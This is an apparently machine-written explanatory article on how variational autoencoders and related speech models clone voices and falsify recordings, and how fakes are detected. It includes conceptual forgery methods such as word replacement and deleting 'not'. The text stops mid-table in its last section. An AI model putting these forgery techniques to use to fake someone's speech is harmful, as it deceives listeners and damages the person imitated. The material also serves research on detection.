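# Variational autoencoders and voice cloning: how sampled speech can falsify recordings, and how it is detected

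## Voices, recordings and the ways of faking them

Voice cloning produces new speech that sounds like a particular person. It can now work from a few seconds of recorded speech. Film studios use cloned voices for dubbing, and people who have lost their speech use them to talk, but fraudsters and propagandists use them too. Related software changes a few words in a genuine recording. One component used in such software is the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks that learns compact descriptions of its training data and can turn new or slightly altered descriptions into plausible data.

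### What a recording holds

Sound is a rapid change in air pressure, and a waveform is the graph of that pressure over time. A computer stores sound by measuring the microphone's signal at a fixed rate, so a digital recording is a long list of numbers. The rate limits the frequencies a recording can capture. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain that capturing a wave takes at least two measurements per cycle, so 8,000 measurements a second capture frequencies up to 4,000 hertz (cycles per second). That is enough for telephone speech, because the telephone network carries only frequencies below 4,000 hertz. Most of the information in speech lies below 10,000 hertz, so full accuracy would take about 20,000 measurements a second.

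Some features of speech are visible in the waveform. During a vowel, the vocal folds open and close regularly, so the waveform repeats. In one vowel from the textbook, it repeats ten times in 38.75 milliseconds, or about 258 times a second. This rate is called the fundamental frequency (F0), and listeners hear it as pitch. The "sh" sound in "election" has no repeating pattern because turbulent air produces irregular noise.

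Vowels are easier to tell apart in a spectrogram. Any complex wave is a sum of simple waves of different frequencies, and software can calculate how strong each frequency is in each short stretch of a recording. A spectrogram plots these strengths, with time running across, frequency running up, and darker areas showing stronger frequencies. Each vowel has dark bands at its own set of frequencies. In one textbook example, the "a" of "had" has peaks near 930, 1,860 and 3,020 hertz.

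Many speech systems use a mel spectrogram, which spaces frequencies according to how far apart they sound to people. The conversion from a frequency f in hertz to mels is

m = 1127 × ln(1 + f/700)

On the mel scale, the first 1,000 hertz take up 1,000 mels and the next 1,000 hertz only about 521, so the low frequencies, where hearing is sharpest, get more of the scale. A mel spectrogram keeps the strengths of the frequencies but discards some of the detail needed to rebuild the wave, so a separate program, the vocoder, has to produce a waveform from it.

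A recording of a politician saying "I won the election" carries both the words and their prosody, which is the pitch, timing and stress with which the politician says them. Ending on a rising pitch instead of a falling one turns the statement into a question. Speakers stress a word by making it louder or longer, or by raising or varying its pitch. Stressing "I" in this sentence counters a claim that someone else won, while stressing "won" counters a claim that the politician lost.

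Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, trace a speaker's vocal identity partly to anatomy, since the length of the vocal folds and the shape of the vocal tract differ from person to person, and partly to habits such as accent, a creaky or breathy voice, and drawing out the ends of phrases. They add that models trained to minimise their average error drift towards the average speaker, so the speech they produce sounds human but not like any particular person.

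The last layer is the sound added by the room and the channel, such as echo, background noise and the effects of the microphone or telephone line. It matters to a forger because an inserted word has to match the audio around it. Jin, Mysore and colleagues (2017) note in *VoCo* that a newly recorded word is hard to match even when the editor has the original narrator, microphone and room.

All of these layers overlap in one signal. Pitch, for example, depends on both the speaker's anatomy and whether they are asking a question. To replace the speaker and leave the rest unchanged, software has to learn to separate the layers, because no row or column of the spectrogram isolates one of them.

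### Synthesis, conversion and editing

Suppose that the politician lost, and that a forger wants a recording of "I won the election".

With text-to-speech (TTS), the forger types a sentence and software produces all of the sound. Usually, one network turns the text into a spectrogram or another intermediate form, and a vocoder turns that into a waveform. Plain TTS uses whatever voice its developers gave it. To clone the politician's voice, the system also needs a description of that voice, usually a speaker embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers) that summarises what identifies a voice. A network computes the embedding from a sample recording, and the result should be nearly the same for any two recordings of one person, whatever the words. The speech generator takes the embedding as input along with the text.

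Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. An actor says "I won the election", and the software makes the same words sound as if a politician said them. A typical converter extracts the spoken content and the pitch from the actor's recording and combines them with the politician's speaker embedding. The actor can thus supply a delivery that typed text lacks. According to Sun and colleagues, converters usually carry over the target's timbre (the colour of a voice) and average prosody, but do not reliably reproduce the target's accent.

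A partial edit changes some words or seconds of an otherwise real recording. If the politician conceded with "I lost the election", the forger only has to replace "lost". The other three words remain bona fide speech, meaning speech recorded from a person rather than synthesised or converted. The new word has to match the voice, prosody and room acoustics of the speech on both sides.

A forger can sometimes falsify a recording without adding a word, for example by cutting the first three words from "I never said I won the election". As *Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech for Text-Based Insertion in Audio Narration* (2021) explains, deleting or moving words takes only a transcript aligned with the audio and some stitching, whereas inserting or replacing them requires generating speech that was never recorded. Princeton University's *Technology edits voices like text* points out that sound editors could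 always reverse a statement by removing the word "not". Such edits are difficult for a detector that looks for traces of synthesis, because every sound in the result is real.

Many recent systems use the output of a neural codec, a network that compresses audio into codes and decodes them back into sound, instead of a spectrogram. ENCODEC, Jurafsky and Martin's example, reduces each second of sound from 24,000 numbers to 75 vectors, replaces each vector with a few entries from learned lists, and rebuilds a waveform from those entries. Because the entries are discrete, like words in a vocabulary, a language model can learn to predict them in sequence.

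### How researchers score fakes and detectors

Speaker similarity is usually the cosine similarity of two speaker embeddings, one from the generated speech and one from a real recording. For embeddings a and b it is a·b / (|a||b|), the cosine of the angle between them. The score runs from −1 to 1, with 1 indicating the same speaker, as in *Unseen Speaker and Language Adaptation for Lightweight Text-To-Speech with Adapters* (2025). It depends on the network that computes the embeddings and on the recording chosen for comparison. A single clip may not be typical of a speaker's voice, so *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports one score against the clip given to the model and another against the average of four clips. Scores from two papers with different set-ups are not comparable. A high score means only that one particular network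 places the two voices close together, and a person who knows the speaker may still hear a difference.

Word error rate measures how intelligible speech is, so even a flat, robotic voice can get a perfect score. Researchers run the speech through a speech recogniser, compare the transcript with the intended text, and divide the number of substituted, missing and added words by the number of words intended. If the recogniser returns "I want the election", one word in four is wrong and the rate is 25%. Some papers count characters instead, including *Learnable Classifier-Free Guidance Null Embeddings for Enhanced Controllable Speech Synthesis* (2026), which uses OpenAI's recogniser, Whisper.

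Researchers measure naturalness by asking listeners to rate speech, usually on a scale from 1 to 5, and averaging the ratings into a mean opinion score (MOS). In a comparative test, listeners hear the same sentence from two systems and rate their preference on a scale from −3 to 3. Sun and colleagues still regard MOS tests as the gold standard, though costly, and report that programs for predicting the ratings agree only imperfectly with people. The 2025 paper on lightweight text-to-speech omitted listening tests on the grounds that cheating by crowd workers distorts them. Quality ratings also do not measure whether listeners would have believed a clip was real, which matters for studying forgery.

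Equal error rate (EER) describes detectors. A detector gives each recording a score, and its user picks a threshold above which a recording counts as fake. Imagine a test with 100 fakes and 100 bona fide recordings, and scores from 0 to 1:

| Threshold | Fakes missed | Bona fide recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| 0.65 | 6 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| 0.80 | 15 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

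Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more fakes. At a threshold of 0.65, both error rates are 6%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 6%. A lower EER is better, and a detector that guesses at random has an EER of 50%.

A detector with a low error rate can still raise mostly false alarms when few recordings are fake. If a newsroom ran this detector at the same threshold on 10,000 recordings, 100 of them fake, it would catch 94 fakes but also flag 594 of the 9,900 genuine recordings, so about six in every seven alarms would be false. The researchers also used the correct labels to find the threshold of 0.65. The threshold that balances the two kinds of error may be different for recordings from another source, with other microphones and other fakes, and the newsroom would have no labels with which to find it.

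### From tape to a three-second sample

The earliest method was splicing. In 1953 a Bell Laboratories researcher named Harris made synthetic speech by joining pieces of magnetic tape that each held one speech sound. Thirty years later Dutch newspapers received an anonymous tape of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan quarrelling over the Falklands War. The Durango Herald reported that British officials soon recognised it as a forgery made from clips of earlier interviews, and that the punk band Crass later said it had made the tape. By the 1990s software could do the splicing, choosing the pieces that joined best from a large database of one speaker's recordings. Adobe's VoCo, demonstrated in November 2016, needed only about 20 minutes of speech, and the user only had to type the words. With WaveNet, introduced the same year, Google showed that a neural network could generate convincing waveforms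 directly. By 2023 Microsoft's VALL-E could copy a voice absent from its training data using a three-second sample. This is zero-shot cloning, which copies a voice from a short sample without retraining the model on that speaker. Shorter samples became sufficient because models were trained on more data. VALL-E was trained on some 60,000 hours of English from more than 7,000 people, according to Jurafsky and Martin.

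Adobe's VoCo set public expectations of what audio editing could do. At the demonstration, its developer, Zeyu Jin, took a clip of the comedian Keegan-Michael Key recalling that he had kissed his dog and his wife, in that order. According to Vice's *After 20 minutes of listening new Adobe tool can make you say anything*, Jin typed over the transcript to make Key say that he had kissed his wife first, and then that he had kissed Jordan Peele, the event's host, three times. The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016) said that recorded voice evidence would "never quite be the same again", but noted that Adobe called VoCo a research project and not yet a product.

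Jin told fxguide's *What sorcery is this?* that the demonstrated version of VoCo was "not based on deep learning", although many viewers had assumed that it used a neural network. It automated splicing very well. According to the paper by Jin and colleagues, VoCo picked a stock text-to-speech voice close to the speaker's, had it say the new word, and then searched the speaker's own recordings for snippets that resembled the result and joined smoothly. For "purchase", in one example, it took the beginning from "pursue", the middle from "speeches" and the end from "this".

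To test VoCo, Jin and colleagues replaced one word in each of 44 sentences, for four voices, using 40 minutes of speech per voice. They told listeners that a sentence might contain an edited word. Listeners took VoCo's fully automatic edits for original recordings 57% of the time with female voices and 68% with male ones. When a person adjusted the difficult cases by hand, the figures rose to 71% and 76%. The researchers suspect that edits to male voices passed as originals more often because male voices sound noisier and the noise hides the joins. Two audio experts, given 80 seconds of recordings, spent between 15 and 36 minutes assembling each word by hand, and listeners rated their work below VoCo's.

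These listeners knew they were listening for edits, which makes the results more impressive, since an unsuspecting audience would presumably catch fewer. Press coverage still overstated what the system could do. Vice's headline claimed it could make people say anything, and fxguide wrote that it could produce whole new sentences with believable cadence. According to the paper, published eight months after the demonstration, the method could produce only a word or a short phrase because it kept the unnatural prosody of the stock voice.

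Neither VoCo nor VALL-E contains a VAE. VALL-E consists of a neural codec and language models that predict the codec's codes. Among the systems that Sun and colleagues list, VITS, a text-to-speech system from 2021, is built around a VAE, and so is YourTTS, which extends VITS to several languages and to speakers absent from its training data. AutoVC, a voice converter from 2019, is an autoencoder but not a variational one. Many voice systems include a VAE and others don't, so a convincing fake is not evidence that one was used. Systems that include a VAE often depend on other components too. AlBadawy and Lyu's voice converter from 2020, for instance, combined a VAE with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell generated data from real data, and used a WaveNet vocoder to produce the final waveform.

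## How a variational autoencoder produces plausible variations

Like a VAE, an ordinary autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an input, such as the spectrogram of a fifth of a second of speech, into a much shorter code called a latent vector. The decoder turns the latent vector back into a spectrogram. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between this spectrogram and the original. The latent vector is too short to hold every detail, so the networks can reconstruct the input well only by using regularities in the data, such as the way the dark bands of a vowel persist over time.

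An autoencoder trained only to minimise reconstruction error can compress recordings well and still be a poor source of new ones. Suppose the latent vector is a single number, and training has placed recordings of "ah" near 3 and recordings of "sh" near 400. The decoder's output at 150 never affected the error during training, so a code of 150 may decode to noise. With dozens of dimensions, training leaves almost all of the latent space untested, and a person choosing a random code does not know which range to choose from. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, note that minimising reconstruction error alone is not enough to produce useful representations.

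### Encoding a recording as a distribution

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, replaced the single code with a probability distribution over codes. For a recording x, the encoder of a VAE outputs two vectors, μ and σ, which give the centre and width of a Gaussian (a bell curve) in each latent dimension. This distribution is the posterior for that recording. The software draws a latent vector z from it, and the decoder has to rebuild the recording from z. Each time the same recording comes up in training, the draw is a little different, so the decoder learns to rebuild the recording from a range of nearby codes.

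The random draw causes a difficulty. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how much a small change in each internal weight would change the error. Software computes them by working backwards from the output, and it cannot work backwards through a random draw. The reparameterisation trick moves the randomness out of the way:

z = μ + σ ⊙ ε, with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian

Here ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The noise ε comes from outside the network, and z is now an ordinary sum. Raising μ by 0.1 raises z by 0.1, and raising σ by 0.1 changes z by 0.1 times ε, so the gradient passes through to the encoder. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per example was enough if each training step averaged over a large enough batch, such as 100 examples. Gradients can also be estimated without this trick, but Kingma and Welling's 2019 introduction cites an experiment in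 which a sophisticated alternative needed about a hundred times as many samples for the same precision.

### The training objective

A VAE also models how recordings are generated. In this model, a latent vector z is drawn from the prior p(z), a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension, and the decoder then gives the probability p(x|z) of each possible recording x. A good model gives the recordings in the training data a high probability. That probability is p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz, an average over every possible latent vector, and nobody can compute this integral exactly when the decoder is a neural network.

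The way round the integral starts from the encoder's posterior, written q(z|x). Since ln p(x) does not depend on z, averaging it over draws from q leaves it unchanged. By the definition of conditional probability, p(x) equals p(x, z)/p(z|x). Multiplying and dividing by q(z|x) inside the logarithm then gives

ln p(x) = E_q[ln (p(x, z)/q(z|x))] + E_q[ln (q(z|x)/p(z|x))]

where E_q means the average over draws from q. The right-hand term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It compares the encoder's posterior with the exact one, p(z|x), and it is never negative. The other term therefore cannot exceed ln p(x), and researchers call it the evidence lower bound. Splitting p(x, z) into p(x|z) p(z) turns it into the VAE's objective:

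L = E_q[ln p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Training adjusts both networks to maximize L. Because L equals ln p(x) minus the gap between the two posteriors, a rise in L means the recordings have become more probable under the model, the encoder's posterior has moved closer to the exact posterior, or both.

The part with ln p(x|z) rewards faithful reconstruction. As Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020), in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, show, a decoder that assumes Gaussian noise of constant size turns this part into the familiar squared error between output and original, apart from constants. The KL term penalises the posterior for straying from the prior, and with Gaussians it has an exact formula, summed over the latent dimensions:

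KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The μ² in the KL term pulls the centre of each posterior towards zero. The rest of the term is smallest at σ = 1 and grows without limit as σ approaches zero. Without the KL term, training could shrink every σ to almost nothing and scatter the centres far apart, which would produce an ordinary autoencoder. With it, the posteriors stay near the origin and partly overlap. Where two posteriors overlap, the decoder has to reconstruct both recordings from the same code, and the error is smallest when the recordings are alike. Training therefore tends to give similar recordings neighbouring codes.

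A small example has two latent dimensions.

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre μ | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Width σ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Noise ε | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Latent vector z = μ + σε | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| KL term, ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) | 0.82 | 0.17 |

The KL term is about 0.99 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Dimension 1 contributes more because its posterior is narrower and lies further from zero, so it specifies the recording more precisely. Reducing its σ from 0.5 to 0.05 would raise its contribution from 0.82 to about 3.0 nats, and training would only do this if the extra precision improved the reconstruction term by more than the KL term increased. A posterior with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the KL term and carries no information about the recording.

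Many developers multiply the KL term by a weight, β, which they tune by hand. Rybkin and colleagues show that for Gaussian decoders, tuning β amounts to changing how much noise the decoder assumes in its output. In their image experiments, a high β reduced detail, while a low β could make newly sampled images unrealistic.

### Four ways to use the latent space

After training, a user can get new data from the decoder by choosing latent vectors in different ways. In the table, recording A is the one from the example above, and recording B has its centre at (−0.6, 0.9).

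| Operation | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the prior | Draw (−0.4, 0.7) from a standard Gaussian | A new item, based on no particular recording |
| Resampling near one code | Keep A's μ and σ, draw new noise (−0.2, 0.5), get (0.9, −0.1) | A subtle variant of A |
| Interpolating | Take the midpoint of A and B, (0.2, 0.2) | A new item that blends A and B |
| Shifting in a chosen direction | Add (0.1, 0.8) to A's centre, get (1.1, 0.3) | A variant of A, subtle if the shift is short |

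Sampling from the prior generates new data without starting from a recording. If the training data came from hundreds of speakers, the result is speech-like sound in no particular person's voice, so on its own it is of little use for imitating a politician. Resampling starts from a real recording and draws from the distribution the encoder assigns to it. The variants stay close to the recording because the decoder has learned to turn all of these draws into approximations of it. The distribution's widths σ set how much the variants can differ.

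Interpolation moves along the line between two codes. The points in between tend to decode sensibly because, under a Gaussian prior, each is at least as probable as the less probable end, as Hsu, Zhang and Glass (2017) point out in *Learning Latent Representations for Speech Generation and Transformation*. When they interpolated between two vowels with an ordinary autoencoder, which has no such prior, the first vowel faded out as the second faded in, whereas the VAE moved the pitch and the resonances gradually. Kingma and Welling's 2013 paper shows the same smoothness in pictures. They decoded a regular grid of two-dimensional codes from a model of handwritten digits, and one digit gradually turns into another across the grid.

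The usual way to find the direction of a shift is to average the codes of two groups of recordings and subtract one average from the other. If recordings with a high pitch have an average code of (0.4, 0.6) and recordings with a low pitch have an average of (0.3, −0.2), the difference is (0.1, 0.8), which is the shift in the table. Adding half of this difference to a recording's code should raise the pitch by less than adding all of it. Shifting is the operation most obviously suited to altering a real recording, because it leaves the rest of the code unchanged. Hsu and colleagues used it to change the speaker or the vowel in short pieces of speech.

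### Blurred output

The decoder must produce a single output for all the recordings whose posteriors cover a given code. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* that a decoder with Gaussian noise of fixed size does best at a code z by outputting a weighted average of the training data. Each item's weight is proportional to the probability that its posterior assigns to z. If two vowels share a code, one with a spectral peak at 900 hertz and the other at 1,100, their average has two weaker peaks or one broad hump instead of a single sharp peak.

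Averaging of this kind is an old problem in speech synthesis. Henter, Lorenzo-Trueba and colleagues (2018) explain in *Deep Encoder-Decoder Models for Unsupervised Learning of Controllable Speech Synthesis* that generating the average speech features is likely to widen the resonance peaks of vowels, and makes a sentence sound the same every time it is generated. Developers have still preferred the average because random variation from a simple Gaussian model sounded worse.

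A second reason for the blur is that the objective penalises a model very heavily for treating a real recording as nearly impossible, but only slightly for assigning some probability to sounds that never occur. A model that cannot fit the data perfectly therefore spreads its probability too widely (Kingma and Welling, 2019). More flexible networks reduce the problem. Adversarial training also discourages blur, because the second network can easily learn to use it to recognise generated data.

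### Posterior collapse

In posterior collapse, the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for some or all dimensions of the latent vector, whatever the recording. The KL term for those dimensions falls to zero, and the decoder learns to ignore them because they contain only noise. Shifting a code along a collapsed dimension therefore makes no audible difference.

Powerful decoders are especially prone to posterior collapse, in which they ignore the latent vector. An autoregressive decoder generates its output piece by piece, basing each piece on the ones before. In audio, each sample differs little from the last, so the decoder can do well without the latent vector. The networks can also collapse early in training because, as Kingma and Welling found, the reconstruction term is weak at the start, and they then have trouble recovering.

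In *λ-VAE*, Demisse (2026) describes how latent dimensions collapse. The KL term pushes σ towards 1 with a force of 1/σ − σ, which fades as σ approaches 1. The reconstruction term pushes the other way, but with some decoders, especially autoregressive ones, its force fades even faster, so σ stays near 1. Demisse reduces the noise fed to the decoder by raising σ to a power λ greater than 1, while still computing the KL term from the original σ. This cut the number of collapsed dimensions from 16 to 1 on a set of handwritten digits and from 13 to 0 on a set of handwritten characters.

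Li and colleagues trace a cause of collapse to the objective. They find that collapse begins once the noise variance that the decoder assumes exceeds the variance of the data in its most variable direction (the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix). At that point the model can treat all the variation in the data as noise. When they tested this on artificial data whose largest variance was 1, the KL term fell to zero when the assumed variance reached 1.

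The two accounts have different practical consequences. The most common remedy for collapse is KL annealing, in which the weight of the KL term starts near zero and rises during training, so that the decoder learns to use the latent vector before the penalty becomes strong. Another, called free bits, stops rewarding the encoder for reducing the information in a group of latent dimensions below a set minimum. In *Learning Latent Representations for Style Control and Transfer in End-to-End Speech Synthesis*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2018) encountered collapse when they added a VAE to a text-to-speech system. They combined annealing with a cruder measure, counting the KL term only at every 100th training step at first and every 400th after step 15,000, and the latent vector stayed in use. If Li and colleagues are right, annealing should not prevent collapse in a model whose assumed noise is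 above the threshold, because the collapsed state is stable there once the penalty reaches its full weight. However, their rule covers decoders with Gaussian noise of fixed size, so it offers little guidance on the autoregressive decoders with which collapse is most severe.

### Mismatch between the prior and the codes in use

Averaging the posteriors of all the training recordings gives the aggregate posterior, the distribution of codes the decoder was trained on. Sampling from the prior works well only if the prior matches this distribution. It rarely matches exactly, because the reconstruction term keeps the posteriors of different recordings apart. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes the resulting "holes", regions that are probable under the prior but contained few codes during training. Ordinary autoencoders have the same problem on a larger scale. *Improving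 Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) reports that codes from holes decode to corrupted images or to sentences with faulty grammar and odd meanings.

Hsu and colleagues found the mismatch in speech. Random samples from their model of 200-millisecond segments looked and sounded reasonable, but samples from a model of one-second segments were less natural and had too many interruptions like those in a "p" or "t". The latent dimensions were more strongly correlated with one another in the longer segments, although they are independent under the prior. The researchers suspected but did not prove that this made the longer samples less natural.

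A heavier KL weight closes the holes but can make reconstruction worse. Demisse shows that the KL term, averaged over the data, is the sum of two quantities: the information that the codes carry about the recordings, and the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior. Training penalizes only the sum, so a heavier weight tends to reduce both. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) shows the extreme case, in which a very high weight left almost no holes but produced poor images because training put too little emphasis on reconstruction. Existing remedies for posterior collapse can also open holes. The 2022 paper on density gaps found none in plain VAEs trained on text, but found them once those remedies had been applied.

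Many later systems keep the first-stage VAE unchanged and train a second model to generate codes. The 2025 paper does this with a learned prior, which reduces a standard measure of mismatch from 0.35 to 0.24. Another option is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that diffusion models avoid holes by design, because their training always ends in the same noise distribution that generation starts from. Holes matter less when someone is altering a recording, because resampling stays close to codes the decoder was trained on. Only long shifts, or interpolation between very different recordings, are likely to land in a hole.

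### Conditional VAEs

A conditional VAE receives extra information c, such as the text of a sentence or the identity of the speaker, and models the recording given c:

L = E_q[ln p(x|z, c)] − KL(q(z|x, c) ‖ p(z|c))

Developers do not always supply c to all three parts. In the text-to-speech system by Zhang and colleagues, the decoder received the text along with the latent vector z, while the prior remained a standard Gaussian. The KL term penalizes each nat of information stored in z, and the decoder already has the words, so training discourages storing them in z again. Instead, z tends to encode what the text does not specify, such as pitch and speaking rate. A user can then change either the text or z while keeping the other fixed, which a plain VAE does not allow.

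This separation tends to occur, but nothing enforces it. If the latent vector has plenty of capacity, it can retain some information about the words or the speaker, which can conflict with a new c.

### Vector-quantised VAEs

van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, introduced the vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE), which picks its codes from a fixed-length list. The list, called a codebook, contains K learned vectors. The encoder outputs a vector, the model replaces it with the nearest vector in the codebook, and the decoder works from the replacement. With a codebook of (1, −1), (0, 0) and (−1, 1), an encoder output of (1.3, −1.3) becomes (1, −1). A piece of speech becomes a sequence of such entries, each of which the model can store as a number between 1 and K.

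Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so training copies the gradient at the decoder's input straight back to the encoder's output, as if the replacement had not happened. The quantity that training minimises has three parts:

−ln p(x|e) + ‖sg[z_e] − e‖² + β‖z_e − sg[e]‖²

Here z_e is the encoder's output, e is the chosen entry, and sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term moves the entry towards the encoder's output, and the third keeps the encoder's output near the entry.

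The KL term is dropped because it is constant. The encoder selects one entry with certainty, and the prior during training gives each entry the same probability, so the term equals ln K for every recording. For a codebook of 512 entries, that is about 6.2 nats, or 9 bits, per code. A constant penalty cannot push the encoder towards ignoring its input, which is why van den Oord and colleagues could pair the model with a powerful autoregressive decoder without posterior collapse. However, *Representation Collapsing Problems in Vector Quantization* (2024) identifies other kinds of collapse, in both the discrete tokens and the embeddings.

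A random sequence of codebook entries does not produce speech, so after training the VQ-VAE, van den Oord and colleagues trained an autoregressive model to predict each entry from the ones before it. Its samples contained clear words and parts of sentences, although the model was trained without transcripts. The researchers also conditioned the decoder on the speaker's identity. Encoding one person's speech and decoding it with another person's identity kept the words and changed the voice. The learned lists in ENCODEC are similar codebooks.

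When a variational autoencoder uses a codebook, a small shift in the encoder's output usually has no effect because the nearest codebook entry stays the same. The shift has an effect only if it makes a different entry the nearest. Variation comes from the model that selects the entries, or from the decoder if it is random.

### The σ-VAE

Language models can also predict continuous latent vectors one after another, without a codebook, but their errors build up because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. Sun, Bao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multimodal Latent Language Modeling with Next-Token Diffusion* that an ordinary VAE is poorly suited to such a model. The widths σ it learns tend to shrink in some dimensions, and a decoder trained only on very precise codes works badly on slightly wrong ones. This variance collapse is the opposite of posterior collapse, in which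 σ grows to 1 and the code loses its information.

Their σ-VAE takes the choice of σ away from the encoder, which outputs only μ. For each training example, the software draws a single number σ from a Gaussian of preset size and uses it in every dimension, so that z = μ + σε as before. Training minimises

‖x̂ − x‖² + β‖μ‖²

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The second part is what remains of the KL formula once σ is outside the encoder's control: the terms in σ no longer depend on the network, and only μ² is left to penalise. The decoder now gets practice with noisy codes in every dimension, and the developer decides how noisy they are.

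Sun, Bao and colleagues tested the argument on images, using σ-VAEs with different fixed values of σ. Without a common technique for strengthening the prompt's influence, their autoregressive generator improved steadily as σ grew. The choice of σ hardly mattered for a diffusion model that produces the whole image at once, as expected if the benefit comes from tolerance of accumulated errors. Microsoft's VibeVoice, which generates long conversations, uses a σ-VAE for this reason, and *VibeVoice* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the fixed variance as a "tolerance zone".

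The name σ-VAE is ambiguous because Rybkin and colleagues had already used it for a different model. Their σ is the size of the noise that the decoder assumes in its output, and their model learns it from the data.

### Why one direction may change several things

In a smooth latent space, a small step produces a small change, but that change may affect several attributes at once. For example, a model might store pitch along its first dimension and speaking rate along its second. If all the codes were rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder reversed the rotation, each dimension would mix pitch with rate. The model would still generate exactly the same speech with exactly the same probabilities, because a standard Gaussian is the same in every direction. The usual encoder, with its separate σ for each dimension, does give some rotations a lower training loss than others, but the rotation with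 the lowest loss need not align the dimensions with attributes that people have names for. Henter and colleagues point out that when controls are learned without labels, it is not clear in advance which audible property each one will change.

Labels help to find a direction, but a direction computed as the difference between two groups of recordings includes everything in which the groups differ on average. If the high-pitched speakers in the data also used a better microphone, shifting a recording towards high pitch will also change the sound of the room and the microphone. Hsu and colleagues had to assume that separate attributes occupy directions at right angles to one another, and this was roughly true for the speakers and speech sounds they checked. Zhang and colleagues found single dimensions that changed only pitch height, pitch variation or speaking rate in a model trained on one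 narrator's audiobooks. Both findings come from particular trained models, and the VAE objective does not guarantee that they will hold for others.

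## Changing the speaker, the sound or the style in latent space

A latent shift computed from recordings of two speakers should change the voice without changing the words. Hsu and colleagues measured how well this works on segments of speech too short to contain most words. Later systems handle whole sentences and use other methods to separate the voice from the words, but this separation remains difficult.

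### Shifting a vowel or a voice

The speech came from TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each, about half a minute per person, with every speech sound timed by hand. Hsu and colleagues cut the recordings into 200-millisecond segments, each about the length of a syllable. Each segment's mel spectrogram has 20 columns of 80 numbers, which the encoder reduced to 128 latent dimensions.

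The VAE trained without labels. Afterwards the researchers used the labels to collect all the segments of one speaker, or of one speech sound, and averaged their codes. To change a segment with code z, they decoded

z′ = z + (μ_target − μ_source)

where μ is now the average code of a group and not the centre of one posterior. Two speakers who read a similar mix of sounds have roughly the same sounds in their averages, so the subtraction should cancel the sounds and leave the difference in voice.

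In one test they changed the vowel /aa/, as in "father", to /ae/, as in "had". The second resonance peak rose, as it should, and the fine lines that depend on the speaker's pitch stayed about where they were. In another they changed a woman, labelled falk0, into a man, labelled madc0. This time the pitch lines moved down and the broad shape of the spectrum stayed the same. Two classifiers, one for speech sounds and one for speakers, then estimated what each segment contained:

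| Change | Probability of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| /aa/ to /ae/ | /aa/ | 34.06% | 0.24% |
| | /ae/ | 0.45% | 29.73% |
| | the original speaker | 50.78% | 41.66% |
| falk0 to madc0 | falk0 | 44.48% | 3.11% |
| | madc0 | 0.02% | 28.71% |
| | the original speech sound | 54.61% | 48.71% |

The sound classifier, which chose among 58 sounds and was right 72.2% of the time, gave the new vowel a probability of 29.73%. It gave the original vowel in the unmodified /aa/ segments 34.06%, so by this measure the new vowel was almost as recognisable as the old one. The new voice was less recognisable. The speaker classifier, which was right 44.2% of the time among 462 people, no longer identified the segments as falk0, but it spread about 68% of its probability over people who were neither falk0 nor madc0.

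The vowel shift lowered the speaker's probability by 9 percentage points, and the speaker shift lowered the original speech sound's probability by 6 points. With perfect separation, neither probability would have changed, so each shift seems to have slightly altered the other attribute too. The figures are averages over only ten segments per change, and the paper does not state whether the "before" segments had also passed through the autoencoder. If they had not, some of the drop comes from blurred reconstruction rather than the shift.

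The correlations between latent dimensions in the one-second model may explain why its random samples sounded worse than the 200-millisecond ones. Suppose that in real speech dimension 1 is high only when dimension 2 is high. Sampling from the prior draws the two independently, so it often pairs a high value in dimension 1 with a low value in dimension 2, a combination that never occurred in the decoder's training. A second of speech contains several sounds that have to fit together, which probably creates more opportunities for such mismatches.

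### Separating the speaker from the words

Later designs give the decoder the speaker's identity during training, as van den Oord and colleagues did with the VQ-VAE, so nobody has to look for a speaker direction afterwards. However, Qian, Zhang and colleagues argue in *AUTOVC* (2019) that training a conditional VAE cannot guarantee a code free of the source speaker, and that the converted speech often sounds over-smoothed. During training, the identity always matches the recording, so a trace of the voice left in the code does no harm until a user supplies a different identity.

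Their converter, AutoVC, uses a plain autoencoder with a narrow code. A speaker encoder, trained beforehand on 3,549 people, produces a speaker embedding. A content encoder compresses the spectrogram from 5,000 numbers per second to 125, and the decoder rebuilds it from the code and the embedding. Since the embedding already supplies the voice, the content encoder can save space by dropping the voice first. If the code is too wide, some of the voice stays in it, and if it is too narrow, it loses some of the words as well. Qian and colleagues compared three widths and trained a classifier to recognise the speaker from the content code alone:

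| Content code | Reconstruction error | Accuracy of the speaker classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 34.6 | 7.5% |
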